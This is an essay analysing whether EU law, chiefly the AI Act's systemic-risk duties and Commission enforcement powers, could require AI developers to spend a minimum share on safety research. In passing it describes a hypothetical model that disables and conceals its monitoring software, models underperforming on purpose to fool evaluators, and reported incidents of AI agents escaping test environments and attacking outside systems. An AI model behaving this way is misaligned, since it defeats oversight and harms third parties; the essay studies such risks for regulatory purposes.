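# Could the EU require AI developers to spend a minimum share on safety research? Legal basis and proportionality

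## What a safety share would require and which EU rules it would have to fit

A safety share is the minimum proportion of its research resources that an AI developer must by law devote to safety research. The resources can be money, staff or compute, which is the processing time on specialised chips needed to train and run models. Safety research is work on keeping AI systems reliable and under human control, and on finding out what harm they could do. Capabilities research makes the systems better at their tasks.

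The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, already regulates the companies that a minimum safety share would bind. It places duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, the versatile models behind chatbots and many other tools, and heavier duties on developers of the most capable ones. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* summarizes the heavier duties as notifying the Commission, assessing and mitigating risks, reporting incidents and protecting the model against cyberattack. None of these is a minimum spending share. Whether the EU could add one depends on which of its legal instruments could contain the rule and how far companies' rights would limit it.

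### An appeal and a pledge

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024 by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, called on large technology companies and public funders to give at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. Bengio and Hinton are among the best-known researchers in machine learning. The paper supports a large share by citing estimates that only 1–3% of AI publications concern safety, but it does not derive the one-third figure. The money would go to work on honesty and robustness, the inner workings of models, tests for dangerous capabilities, defences against misuse, and ways to reflect the values of many populations.

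They asked regulators for measures such as mandatory incident reporting, access for outside auditors, and a burden of proof on developers to show that their plans keep risk within acceptable limits. They did not ask for a law on budgets, so a safety share in EU law would turn their appeal into a legal obligation.

Three months before that paper, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced a new team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), it committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Less than a year later, it disbanded the team. Half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team had never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI reassessed its compute budgets every quarter, and teams could ask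 for extra chips in between. According to the sources, the Superalignment team did ask, and managers routinely refused. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

One of them added that nobody had fixed how to calculate the 20%, which matters more to a lawmaker than the broken promise does. The team did not know whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% a year for three years and the bulk at the end.

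In the summer of 2024, five US senators asked OpenAI what steps it was taking to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research and, if it was taking none, what the real percentage was (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, *Letter to OpenAI*). The company replied that it would continue to uphold its promise of 20% for safety-related research over multiple years (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers*, 2024). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, worded the promise differently in a post, as at least 20% for "safety efforts across the entire company" (NDTV, *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers*).

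OpenAI's promise had become broader over time. In 2023 OpenAI set the compute aside for controlling superintelligent systems and described its work on the safety of existing models as additional to that. The later term "safety efforts" covers both. OpenAI has some defence, since the original announcement also expected many teams to contribute, and an under-resourced Superalignment team does not prove that the company as a whole fell short. But outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI kept the promise without a definition of what counts towards it.

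The base of the percentage can change the result just as much. Suppose a company's compute doubles every year. One-fifth of what it held at the start is 20% of its compute in the first year and 2.5% in the fourth. If the promise meant 20% in total, split equally over four years, the fourth-year figure is about 0.6%.

### The specimen rule and three variants

A legal test needs a definite text. The following one is a hypothetical, written for the purpose:

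> Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk must devote at least 20% of their yearly research compute to safety research.

A provider is the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. "Systemic risk" is the AI Act's label for its strictest tier of models. The required percentage applies to the current year's compute, so the safety share cannot shrink as the company grows.

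Let *S* be a provider's yearly compute for safety research and *R* its compute for all other research. The rule requires *S* ≥ 0.2 × (*S* + *R*), or equivalently *R* ≤ 4*S*, so each unit of safety compute permits four units of other research. A one-third rule would permit two. A provider with 60 units of research compute, 6 of them for safety, could comply by raising safety research to 12 units while keeping the total at 60, or by leaving safety at 6 and cutting the total to 30. The rule therefore also limits other research, and the limit first affects providers that have run out of good safety experiments.

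This base, research compute, excludes the compute that a provider uses to serve its customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that choice. The paper models a single planner who divides a laboratory's compute between safety research, other research and customer services over a "takeoff period" of dangerous progress. In the model, a planner who takes the safety compute from customer services, and takes most of it early, captures nearly all the gains available from rules that also cut other research. The specimen rule instead draws on the research budget and sets the same minimum every year. In this stylised model, danger ends with the takeoff period, and safety learning depends on the share of compute rather than its amount. The model yields no figure fit for a statute, but it makes both the base and the timing of a safety share open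 questions.

Deciding what counts as safety research is harder still. In August 2026 OpenAI announced new safeguards, including more use of AI models to monitor other models during training and testing. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the safeguards add an average of 20% to the compute burden of parts of OpenAI's training. That figure happens to match the specimen rule, but the money goes to monitoring, which produces little new knowledge. If the law counted such monitoring, a provider could comply with hardly any research, but if it did not, a provider would get no credit for an expensive safeguard.

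Some methods serve both safety and commercial purposes. OpenAI listed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, among its current techniques for aligning AI. The same method makes a chatbot more pleasant to use, which helps sell it. Measuring the share in compute would also miss safety work that needs people more than chips, such as assessing how someone might misuse a model.

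Three other rules would serve the same aim. Under a *risk-proportionate duty*, a provider would have to give safety work resources in proportion to the risks of its models, but the law would set no figure. The provider would first judge how much is enough, and the regulator would review that judgement. This would avoid an arbitrary percentage but make a breach hard to prove.

A *levy* would oblige providers to pay into a fund for safety research at outside institutions, such as universities or public institutes. The regulator would only have to collect the money, without inspecting how companies label their experiments. But the researchers it funds may lack the access to unreleased models that a provider's own staff have. A compulsory payment also looks like a tax, and the EU's powers over taxes are narrower than its powers over products.

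A *disclosure duty* would let the provider decide how to allocate its resources and require it only to report what it spends on safety. The senators' question to OpenAI was an informal version of this. The duty would still need a definition of safety research, or each company would report whatever makes it look best. OpenAI described its 20% figure in three different ways within thirteen months.

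### Which companies the rule would reach

The AI Act sorts general-purpose models into two tiers, mainly by the amount of compute used to train them. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, which puts it in the upper tier. Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act obligations on general purpose AI model providers* explains that a provider can contest this presumption, and that the Commission can itself place a model in the upper tier based on criteria such as the size of the training data or the number of registered users. The duties for both tiers have applied since 2 August 2025. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, has been able to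 enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

The upper tier was meant to be small. The independent experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary Code of Practice for these models, wrote in July 2025 that they had assumed the tier would include "only about 5-15 providers". They gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the models concerned. They urged the Commission to update the threshold, warning that it would soon stop singling out the most advanced models because, by some estimates, hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years.

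In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported that, as of April 2026, tens of models were likely to pass the threshold of 10^25 operations in the coming months. The article also reported that experts and EU governments had asked for a change, but the European Commission had not committed to one. The Commission describes the threshold as under review.

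These later figures count models, and one provider can have several. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that in August 2026 the AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Every provider of a general-purpose model must publish such a summary, so that number is weak evidence of how many companies are in the upper tier. The drafters' range of 5 to 15 is still the best guide, and it is more likely to prove too low than too high if the threshold stays where it is. This matters for a safety share because a company that has only just crossed the threshold with its one large model would face the same 20% as Google.

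The AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which includes the amendments of July 2026. A safety share with the same scope would govern how an American developer uses data centres in America, and the EU would enforce it by making access to European customers conditional on compliance.

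### The order of EU rules

Under Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union, the EU has only the powers that its member states have conferred on it in the treaties. This principle of conferral means that every EU law needs a legal basis, a treaty article that allows the EU to act on the subject. Article 5 also requires measures to be proportionate. A measure must suit its aim, restrict no more than necessary and impose no burden that is excessive in relation to that aim.

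The EU treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union, which have equal legal value, rank highest in EU law. The Charter binds the EU institutions when they legislate, and its rights include the freedom to conduct a business. EU legislation ranks below the treaties and the Charter. The most direct kind is a regulation, such as the AI Act, which applies in every member state without a national law to carry it out. The European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of ministers from the member states, normally adopt regulations together on a proposal from the Commission.

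The Commission can make rules alone only when an existing law gives it the power to do so. A *delegated act* (Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union) supplements or amends non-essential parts of that law. Parliament and Council must decide the essential elements, meaning the political choices. An *implementing act* (Article 291) sets uniform conditions for carrying out the law without adding to its substance. The Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in force since 10 August 2026, is typical. It covers how the Commission appoints experts to evaluate a model, how a provider gives them technical access and how a provider under investigation can see the case file.

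The Code of Practice of July 2025 is not part of this ladder. Providers can sign it to demonstrate that they comply with the AI Act, and the Commission and the member states have confirmed that it is adequate for that purpose. Providers that choose not to sign can show compliance in other ways.

A rule that conflicts with a higher one is invalid, so the limits on the specimen rule would depend on the type of act that contained it. A new regulation would have to comply with the treaties and the Charter. A delegated act would also have to stay within the power that Parliament and the Council granted in the AI Act. A delegated act is quicker to adopt, but opponents would have more grounds to challenge it.

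The Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg would hear a legal challenge to a safety share. A provider can challenge a Commission decision addressed to it, usually within two months, and can argue in the same case that the rule behind the decision is unlawful. To challenge a regulation itself, a company must show that the regulation concerns it directly and individually, a test that the Court has applied strictly since its *Plaumann* judgment of 1963. Belonging to a small, identifiable group of companies is not enough if the law defines that group by general criteria, such as a compute threshold. Member states do not have to meet this test. A national court that doubts the validity of an EU rule cannot annul it and must refer the question to Luxembourg. The first judgment on a safety share would thus probably come from a case brought by a government soon after adoption, or by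 a provider after the Commission enforced the rule against it.

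## Whether the AI Act's systemic-risk duties already require safety research

The quickest way to impose a minimum share would be under existing law, which the AI Office could try if the AI Act already required providers to do safety research. The relevant duties are in Article 55, which applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. Its wording can support a duty to do particular research in particular circumstances, but it gives no basis for requiring a minimum share of a company's resources.

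### The four duties in Article 55

Point (a) of Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to test its model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. A provider complies by testing its own model with the best available methods and has no duty to invent better ones. Still, point (a) comes close to requiring some research, because designing a test for a new capability can itself be research.

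Point (b), the broadest, obliges the provider to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources", whether the risks stem from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use. Any argument for a research duty has to rest mainly on these words.

Point (c) requires the provider to document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, together with possible corrective measures. Finding the cause may take substantial investigation, but that work starts only after an incident has happened. Point (d) requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, which can be expensive, though most of the money would go to known protections.

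Article 3(65) defines which risks count as systemic, and *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) divides the definition into three elements. The risk must be significant, for example for public health, safety or fundamental rights. It must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models, and it must be able to spread at scale across the value chain (the companies and users that build on a model). Effects that are only "reasonably foreseeable" also count. Still, most ideas of safety research cover more than these risks. The agenda in Bengio and Hinton's *Science* paper, for example, included ways to reflect the values of many populations, and much of that work would not address a systemic risk in this sense.

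Two recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, help interpret Article 55. A recital can clarify an article but cannot override it, as Pistillo explains in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). Recital 114 gives examples of continuous risk mitigation: risk-management policies, monitoring after release, measures "along the entire model's lifecycle" and cooperation with other companies in the value chain. Research is not among them, although the list is open-ended.

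Recital 115 covers serious incidents that occur despite a provider's efforts to prevent them, which implies that proper efforts can fail. This fits a duty to take adequate measures better than a duty to solve every safety problem.

### The argument that mitigation implies research

Article 55 arguably requires providers to do safety research. It covers risks from development, so it applies well before a model reaches customers, and providers must follow the state of the art. For some risks, no adequate mitigation exists yet. The usual example is loss of control, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions and people cannot reliably stop it. On this argument, a provider that must mitigate such a risk has to do research to find out how.

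The claim about development is sound. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the compute threshold or of learning that it will. If the provider disputes the classification and loses, the duties apply from when the model met the threshold. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) adds that the Commission's guidelines treat the original provider's later work on a model as part of the same lifecycle as its large pre-training run, the main stage of training, in which the model learns from a very large body of data. This does not cover the many smaller experiments that a laboratory runs before pre-training, though they use part of the research compute on which the specimen rule would calculate its 20%.

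The claim about the state of the art is weaker. In Article 55 the phrase appears only in point (a), where it describes protocols and tools for evaluation, and not in point (b), on mitigation. Outdated mitigation does not seem to count as mitigation, but a provider could keep up with the field by adopting methods that universities or competitors have published, without doing any research of its own.

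Even if some risks have no adequate technical mitigation, a provider can respond without doing safety research, by restricting access to the model or not releasing it. The Code of Practice does cover such risks. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that its catalogue of systemic risks includes loss of control, alongside major accidents and help with building chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), which discusses whether the AI Act covers a particular biology model, describes restricting access as a typical mitigation. Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, which Pistillo quotes, signatories may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable, so a provider can comply by stopping.

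The main flaw in the argument is that Article 55 does not oblige anyone to release a model. The argument shows only that a provider may need research to release a certain model safely.

Even where research is unavoidable, Article 55 requires a provider to address a model's risks, not to devote a set share of its budget to safety. Suppose one provider has 1,000 units of yearly research compute and another has 50, and each needs 5 units of safety research to fix the same flaw. The fix takes 0.5% of the larger company's research compute and 10% of the smaller one's. Both have mitigated the risk, but both would breach the specimen rule, which would require 200 units from the first and 10 from the second. A third company could satisfy the specimen rule by devoting 20% to excellent research on future systems, yet violate Article 55 by releasing its current model with the flaw still in it.

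Mitigation also has a narrower purpose than research. Once a provider has dealt with its model's risks, point (b) does not require it to learn why the fix worked or whether it would work on other models, or to publish what it learned. Article 55(3) applies confidentiality rules to the information that authorities obtain under the article, including trade secrets. Much of the case for a safety share depends on producing knowledge that helps the whole field, and a duty to mitigate the risks of one's own model may produce very little of it.

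The wording also offers no way to calculate a percentage. "Adequate" mitigation depends on how dangerous the model is and how hard the problem is to fix, and neither is proportional to a company's research compute. Signatories to the Code of Practice are expected to give appropriate resources to risk management, but the Code doesn't set a figure either.

### Research that the AI Act leaves out

Three provisions keep parts of AI research outside the AI Act. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems developed and put into service (supplied for first use) solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity on a model before it is placed on the market or put into service. Article 3(63), which defines general-purpose AI models, excludes models used for research or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

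The scope of Article 2(6) depends on what "scientific" means. Recital 25 contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research, but the AI Act defines neither term. Pistillo draws on REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research develops a product or scales up its production. By analogy, scientific AI research would be small, contained and not aimed at improving a commercial model.

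The examples that best fit this description are safety research. One is work on "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw, such as a hidden harmful behaviour, to test whether safety training removes it. Another is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a neural network. OpenAI, for instance, trained models with an architecture similar to the outdated GPT-2 and forced most of their internal values to zero, which made their workings easier to trace.

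Pistillo doubts that the analogy holds throughout. The Large Hadron Collider is enormous and plainly scientific, so size is a poor test of whether a project is scientific. Purpose is a better test, but it becomes less clear when general findings later help to train a commercial model.

These exclusions make it harder to find a research duty in Article 55, since it would be odd for the AI Act to require research while exempting many of the models used in it. But they do not rule one out, because Article 2(6) exempts research models and not the companies that build them, and a company must still mitigate the risks of the models it sells. Parliament and the Council could also require research in a later law. In practice, the AI Office would see little of the research that a safety share is meant to increase, because the AI Act's documentation duties do not apply to exempt research models.

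### Models in development and models kept in-house

Article 2(8) excludes development activity before release, while Article 55(1)(b) covers risks from development, so the two seem to conflict. They are compatible if a provider that places a model on the EU market is also responsible for risks that arose during its development. The Commission goes further and expects providers to act before release, as its notification rule shows.

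A separate and more contested question is whether the AI Act covers models that a company never releases. It matters because companies often use their best models internally before releasing them. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in May 2026 that internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones.

Pistillo gives arguments for and against applying the AI Act to models used only in-house. The Act applies to providers that place general-purpose models *on the market*. For AI systems, meaning complete tools built around a model, it also covers *putting into service*, which includes a company's own use. On a plain reading, a model that stays in-house is therefore outside the Act. However, recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service.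 This would bring most internal models within the Act, because companies normally connect them to software and tools, without which they are much less useful. Pistillo finds this the more persuasive argument for coverage. He adds that excluding in-house models would produce a strange result, since the Act would cover internal systems built on weaker models but miss the most capable ones.

The Commission also interprets "placing on the market" fairly broadly. Its FAQ includes internal use if the process is essential for a product or service offered to others, or affects people's rights in the EU. Recital 97 contains an exception for purely internal processes, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) states that models with systemic risk cannot benefit from it. However, the guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act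 authoritatively. It is also unclear how much use inside the EU is necessary, so a model used only by engineers in California may well not be covered.

If the broad reading prevails, the AI Act would apply to more models but still not to a research budget as such. The specimen rule's research compute would include failed experiments, small prototypes and work on models that never approach the threshold, and Article 55 would cover hardly any of these.

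### Why a fine could not rest on an unwritten percentage

If the AI Office nevertheless fined a provider for spending 5% of its research compute on safety, arguing that adequate mitigation takes 20%, the provider would invoke legal certainty, the principle that people must be able to tell from the law what it requires of them. In *Könecke* (1984), a dispute over agricultural aid, the Court of Justice held that even a non-criminal penalty needs a clear and unambiguous legal basis. Article 49 of the Charter similarly provides that nobody may be found guilty of an offence that the law did not define when they acted. Although the article refers to criminal offences, the EU courts also apply the underlying principle to fines on companies for breaking competition law.

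A fine can be lawful even if the rule behind it is worded generally, as long as a company could foresee, with legal advice if necessary, that its conduct was forbidden. In *Rosneft* (2017) the Court allowed member states to punish breaches of the EU's sanctions on Russia even before it had clarified the disputed terms. The requirement of "adequate" cybersecurity can pass this test in a clear case, because any competent adviser would warn a provider not to leave a model's files on an unprotected server. But an adviser could not work out from Article 55 whether the minimum for safety research is 5%, 20% or 35%.

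The vagueness of "systemic risk" strengthens the provider's position. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the term stands in for uncertainty about what these models might do, and that the AI Act leaves key decisions about its content to providers. In the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026), Christoph Winter, the commentary's general editor, said that many of the most important provisions on such models "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation". A regulator can more easily reject a provider's reasonable interpretation for the future than punish the provider for having followed it.

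A harmonised European standard might eventually define the systemic-risk duties more precisely. Under Article 55(2), a provider that complies with such a standard is presumed to have met the duties it covers. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, no such standard exists yet for general-purpose models. Until one does, providers initially choose how to meet their duties, whether or not they have signed the Code of Practice.

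The Commission could still fine a company that neglected its duties by failing to test its model or by releasing it without sensible safeguards. A tiny safety budget could help to prove the neglect, but it would not itself be the offence.

### A model that nobody knows how to make safe

A hypothetical provider has trained a model with 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold, and intends to sell it in the EU. In tests on long tasks with access to a computer, the model switches off the software that monitors it in 3 out of 100 runs and hides that it has done so. Further training reduces this to 1 in 100, but the testers have no accepted method for telling whether the model has lost the tendency or has learned to recognise tests.

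The provider must already have notified the Commission, because the model passed the threshold. Under point (a), it has to document the tests, including the result it cannot explain. Under point (b), it has to assess whether the risk is systemic, which it very likely is, since the behaviour depends on advanced capabilities and thousands of customers could soon be running the model. The provider must then mitigate the risk. Selling the model unchanged with a warning in the manual would almost certainly be a breach. The provider could instead sell a version without computer access, limit the model to vetted customers who approve each step, or not release it. The cybersecurity duty in point (d) also becomes more demanding, because someone who stole the model would ignore these restrictions. Point (c) does not apply yet, because a bad test result is not a serious incident.

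Article 55 does not specify how much risk may remain. The provider has to judge, for example, whether a failure in 1 of 100 runs is tolerable if a person approves each step, and the Commission can disagree. If the provider decides not to release the product but lets its own engineers use the model, whether Article 55 still applies depends on whether it covers internal use, which is disputed.

The article also leaves open whether the provider must look for a real solution. It does not have to if it withholds the model, but if it wants to sell the full version, it needs evidence that the model is safe enough and may have to do research to get it. How much research it needs depends on the problem. If finding a solution took half of the company's research compute, a 20% share would not be enough for a lawful release. The provider might need almost no research of its own if a university published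 a reliable test.

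## What the Commission could demand of a single provider

If the Commission disagrees with a provider about how much remaining risk is acceptable, it can act against that provider alone. Articles 91 to 94 and 101 of the AI Act give it powers that range from requesting information to taking a model off the market. It could probably use them to make a provider study a specific flaw in its model, but it could not order the provider to spend 20% of its research compute on safety. If the provider offered to spend such a share, the Commission could make that commitment binding.

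### The powers and their triggers

| Step | Trigger | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | The Commission needs the information to assess compliance | Supply documents and answers |
| Model evaluation (Article 92) | The information is insufficient, or the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk | Give access to the model |
| Request to comply (Article 93(1)(a)) | The provider falls short of its duties under Articles 53 and 54 | Take appropriate measures |
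| Request for mitigation (Article 93(1)(b)) | An evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level | Implement mitigation measures |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93(1)(c)) | The step is "necessary and appropriate" | Limit or end the model's availability |
| Fine (Article 101) | The provider intentionally or negligently breaks the rules or refuses one of the requests above | Pay up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher |

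The European Commission can request information from a provider without suspecting a breach. In the Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, Article 91 requires only that the information be necessary for assessing compliance, and that the request state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. The Commission could therefore ask how much compute a provider devotes to a risk it claims to have mitigated. A regular demand for figures on the whole research budget would be harder to justify, because most of that budget has no bearing on Article 55.

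Before an evaluation, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. Article 92 mentions one likely trigger for an evaluation, a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The panel can issue such an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk, according to the Commission's online summary of Article 90.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the implementing act on evaluations and proceedings, allows access to the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), the computers that host it and anything the provider's own employees can use. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, welcomed this broad access in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), because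 evaluators who can only send a model questions may not notice when it underperforms on purpose. But the access doesn't extend to the company's accounts, so an evaluation can show that a model is dangerous without showing how much its developer spends on research.

The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before requesting information, access or measures. It already holds less formal talks, which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes as a "first tool of choice", and the formal powers are for cases where talking is not enough.

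Under point (a) of Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU, but not with Article 55, which covers systemic risk. If a provider neglects a systemic risk, the Commission therefore has to evaluate the model and request mitigation, restrict the model, or fine the provider for breaching Article 55. Article 94 gives the provider procedural rights from the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, including a statement of the exact grounds for a measure and, unless the matter is urgent, at least ten working days to respond before the Commission adopts it.

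Article 101 caps fines at 3% of turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher, so the EUR 15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below EUR 500 million. Christoph (2026) calculates in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed EUR 9 billion. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

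The implementing regulation lets the Commission act faster in an emergency. It can take interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and the provider appears at first sight to have broken the law. Research is usually too slow to help in such a case.

### Whether "mitigation measures" could include research

Suppose the AI Office evaluates the hypothetical model that sometimes switches off the software monitoring it. The Commission could ask the provider to restrict the model's access to computers. It is less clear that the Commission could also ask the provider to investigate whether further training has removed the tendency or only taught the model to recognise tests.

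The AI Act does not define "mitigation measures". To choose an effective safeguard, the provider needs to know why the model misbehaves, so studying the cause could count as part of mitigation. Recital 164, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces, refers to risk mitigation measures "in the case of identified systemic risks", and this model's risk is specific enough to meet that description.

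Article 93 of the AI Act allows the Commission to request that a provider *implement* measures, which suggests measures that already exist and so may not cover an order to carry out a study. A study does not reduce the risk while it is under way and may end without an answer. The Commission would have a stronger legal case if it restricted the model and specified what evidence would persuade it to lift the restriction, which would give the provider a reason to do the research. An order for a study with a defined question and a deadline might also survive a challenge, provided that other safeguards controlled the risk in the meantime.

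The Commission almost certainly could not order a provider to spend 20% of its research compute on safety, because Article 93 allows only necessary and appropriate measures. The Commission would be concerned about one risk from one model, but the percentage would apply to all of the company's research. If a flaw takes 5 units of compute to fix, it cannot justify an order to spend 200 on safety.

The Commission would also need evidence from an evaluation under Article 92 that raises a "serious and substantiated concern". A newspaper report or the provider's own incident report could prompt an evaluation but could not replace it. No court has yet interpreted the phrase, but the word "concern" suggests that the Commission need not prove that harm will happen.

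Two older judgments indicate what "substantiated" might mean. In *Pfizer* (2002), about antibiotics in animal feed, the EU's lower court allowed precautionary measures without conclusive scientific proof but ruled out measures based on conjecture. In *Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice required the Commission's evidence to be accurate, reliable, consistent and capable of supporting its conclusions. By that standard, the Commission would need reproducible test results and a credible account of how the flaw could cause large-scale harm in the EU.

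The hypothetical model would probably meet this test, at least for a measure limiting its computer access. A low research budget would not meet it, because the test requires a finding about a model.

### Making a provider's own offer binding

A provider can avoid this dispute by offering to do the research. Under Article 93(3), if the provider of a model with systemic risk offers, during a structured dialogue, commitments to mitigate that risk, the Commission may make them binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Because this provision requires neither a prior evaluation nor a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission could obtain binding commitments long before it had the evidence for an order.

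Christoph compares this procedure to commitments in EU competition law, where a company under investigation offers to change its conduct and the Commission closes the case without finding an infringement. The Court of Justice reviews such commitments leniently. In *Alrosa* (C-441/07 P, 2010), the diamond company De Beers had promised to stop buying rough diamonds from Alrosa, a Russian competitor, and the Commission had made the promise binding. Alrosa argued that ending the purchases completely was excessive, and the lower court agreed.

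The Court of Justice overturned that judgment. It held that the Commission only has to check that the commitments address its concerns and that the company has not offered less burdensome ones that would work equally well. The Commission doesn't have to look for a milder solution itself. A company that offers commitments accepts that they may go beyond what the Commission could have ordered.

If the same reasoning applies to the AI Act, a provider could offer to spend a minimum share on safety research, even though the Commission has no power to impose one. No court has confirmed this, but it is likely because the two procedures are similar. A provider threatened with a recall may not be making its offer freely, but companies in competition cases also negotiate under threat, because they can be fined up to 10% of turnover.

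The commitment would still have to address a systemic risk. OpenAI's promise of 20% for "safety efforts" would be too vague. A provider could instead promise to spend 20% of its research compute for two years on detecting models that behave differently when tested. It would also define research compute and report to the AI Office every year.

The Commission would also have to consider other companies' contracts. In *Canal+* (C-132/19 P, 2020), the film studio Paramount had promised not to enforce clauses that stopped broadcasters from serving viewers in other countries. The French broadcaster Canal+ had such clauses in its contract with Paramount. The Court annulled the Commission's decision to make the promise binding because the Commission had not properly weighed the effect on Canal+'s contractual rights. A business partner with a contractual right to some of an AI developer's compute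 could bring a similar case if a research commitment took that compute away.

Enforcing a commitment may be harder than obtaining it. In competition law, the Commission can fine a company for breaking a binding commitment, but Article 101 of the AI Act has no such ground. It allows fines for failing to comply with a measure requested under Article 93, and a provider could argue that the Commission never requested what it offered. The implementing regulation lets the Commission reopen closed proceedings if a provider breaks its commitments, but the Commission might then have to prove an infringement of the AI Act.

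Periodic penalty payments, which accumulate until a company complies, would suit a research commitment that runs for years. Article 101 mentions them in passing. Uuk pointed out in April 2026 that neither the Act nor the draft implementing regulation sets their grounds, procedure or maximum. The final regulation sets time limits for imposing them but adds none of these missing rules.

Even a well-enforced commitment would not create a common minimum, because a Commission decision binds only the company to which it is addressed. That company would bear the cost while its competitors remained free to spend less, so it would have little reason to offer a commitment unless it feared a harsher measure. The Commission could not threaten every provider with a recall to obtain 20% from each, since it would need grounds for concern about each provider's model. If it tried, providers could accuse it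 of misusing its powers to create a general rule that Parliament and the Council had never adopted. Commitments from every current provider would still not bind the next company to cross the compute threshold.

### The first requests in 2026

So far the Commission has publicly used only the mildest of these powers, the request for information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but the earlier date is more likely because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers that week. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, which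 Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) says she published on the weekend of 29 August.

Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models. It also asked what access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. These questions concern safeguards that the companies already have. None of the published accounts mentions a question about research spending.

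The requests followed several incidents. In July, AI agents running on two OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic had disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests.

In such cases, it is unclear whether the AI Act covers a model that is still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Some lawyers disagree, and they can reasonably cite the Act's exclusion for development work before release. If they are right, the Commission could not demand mitigation on the basis of such an escape unless the model was also on the market.

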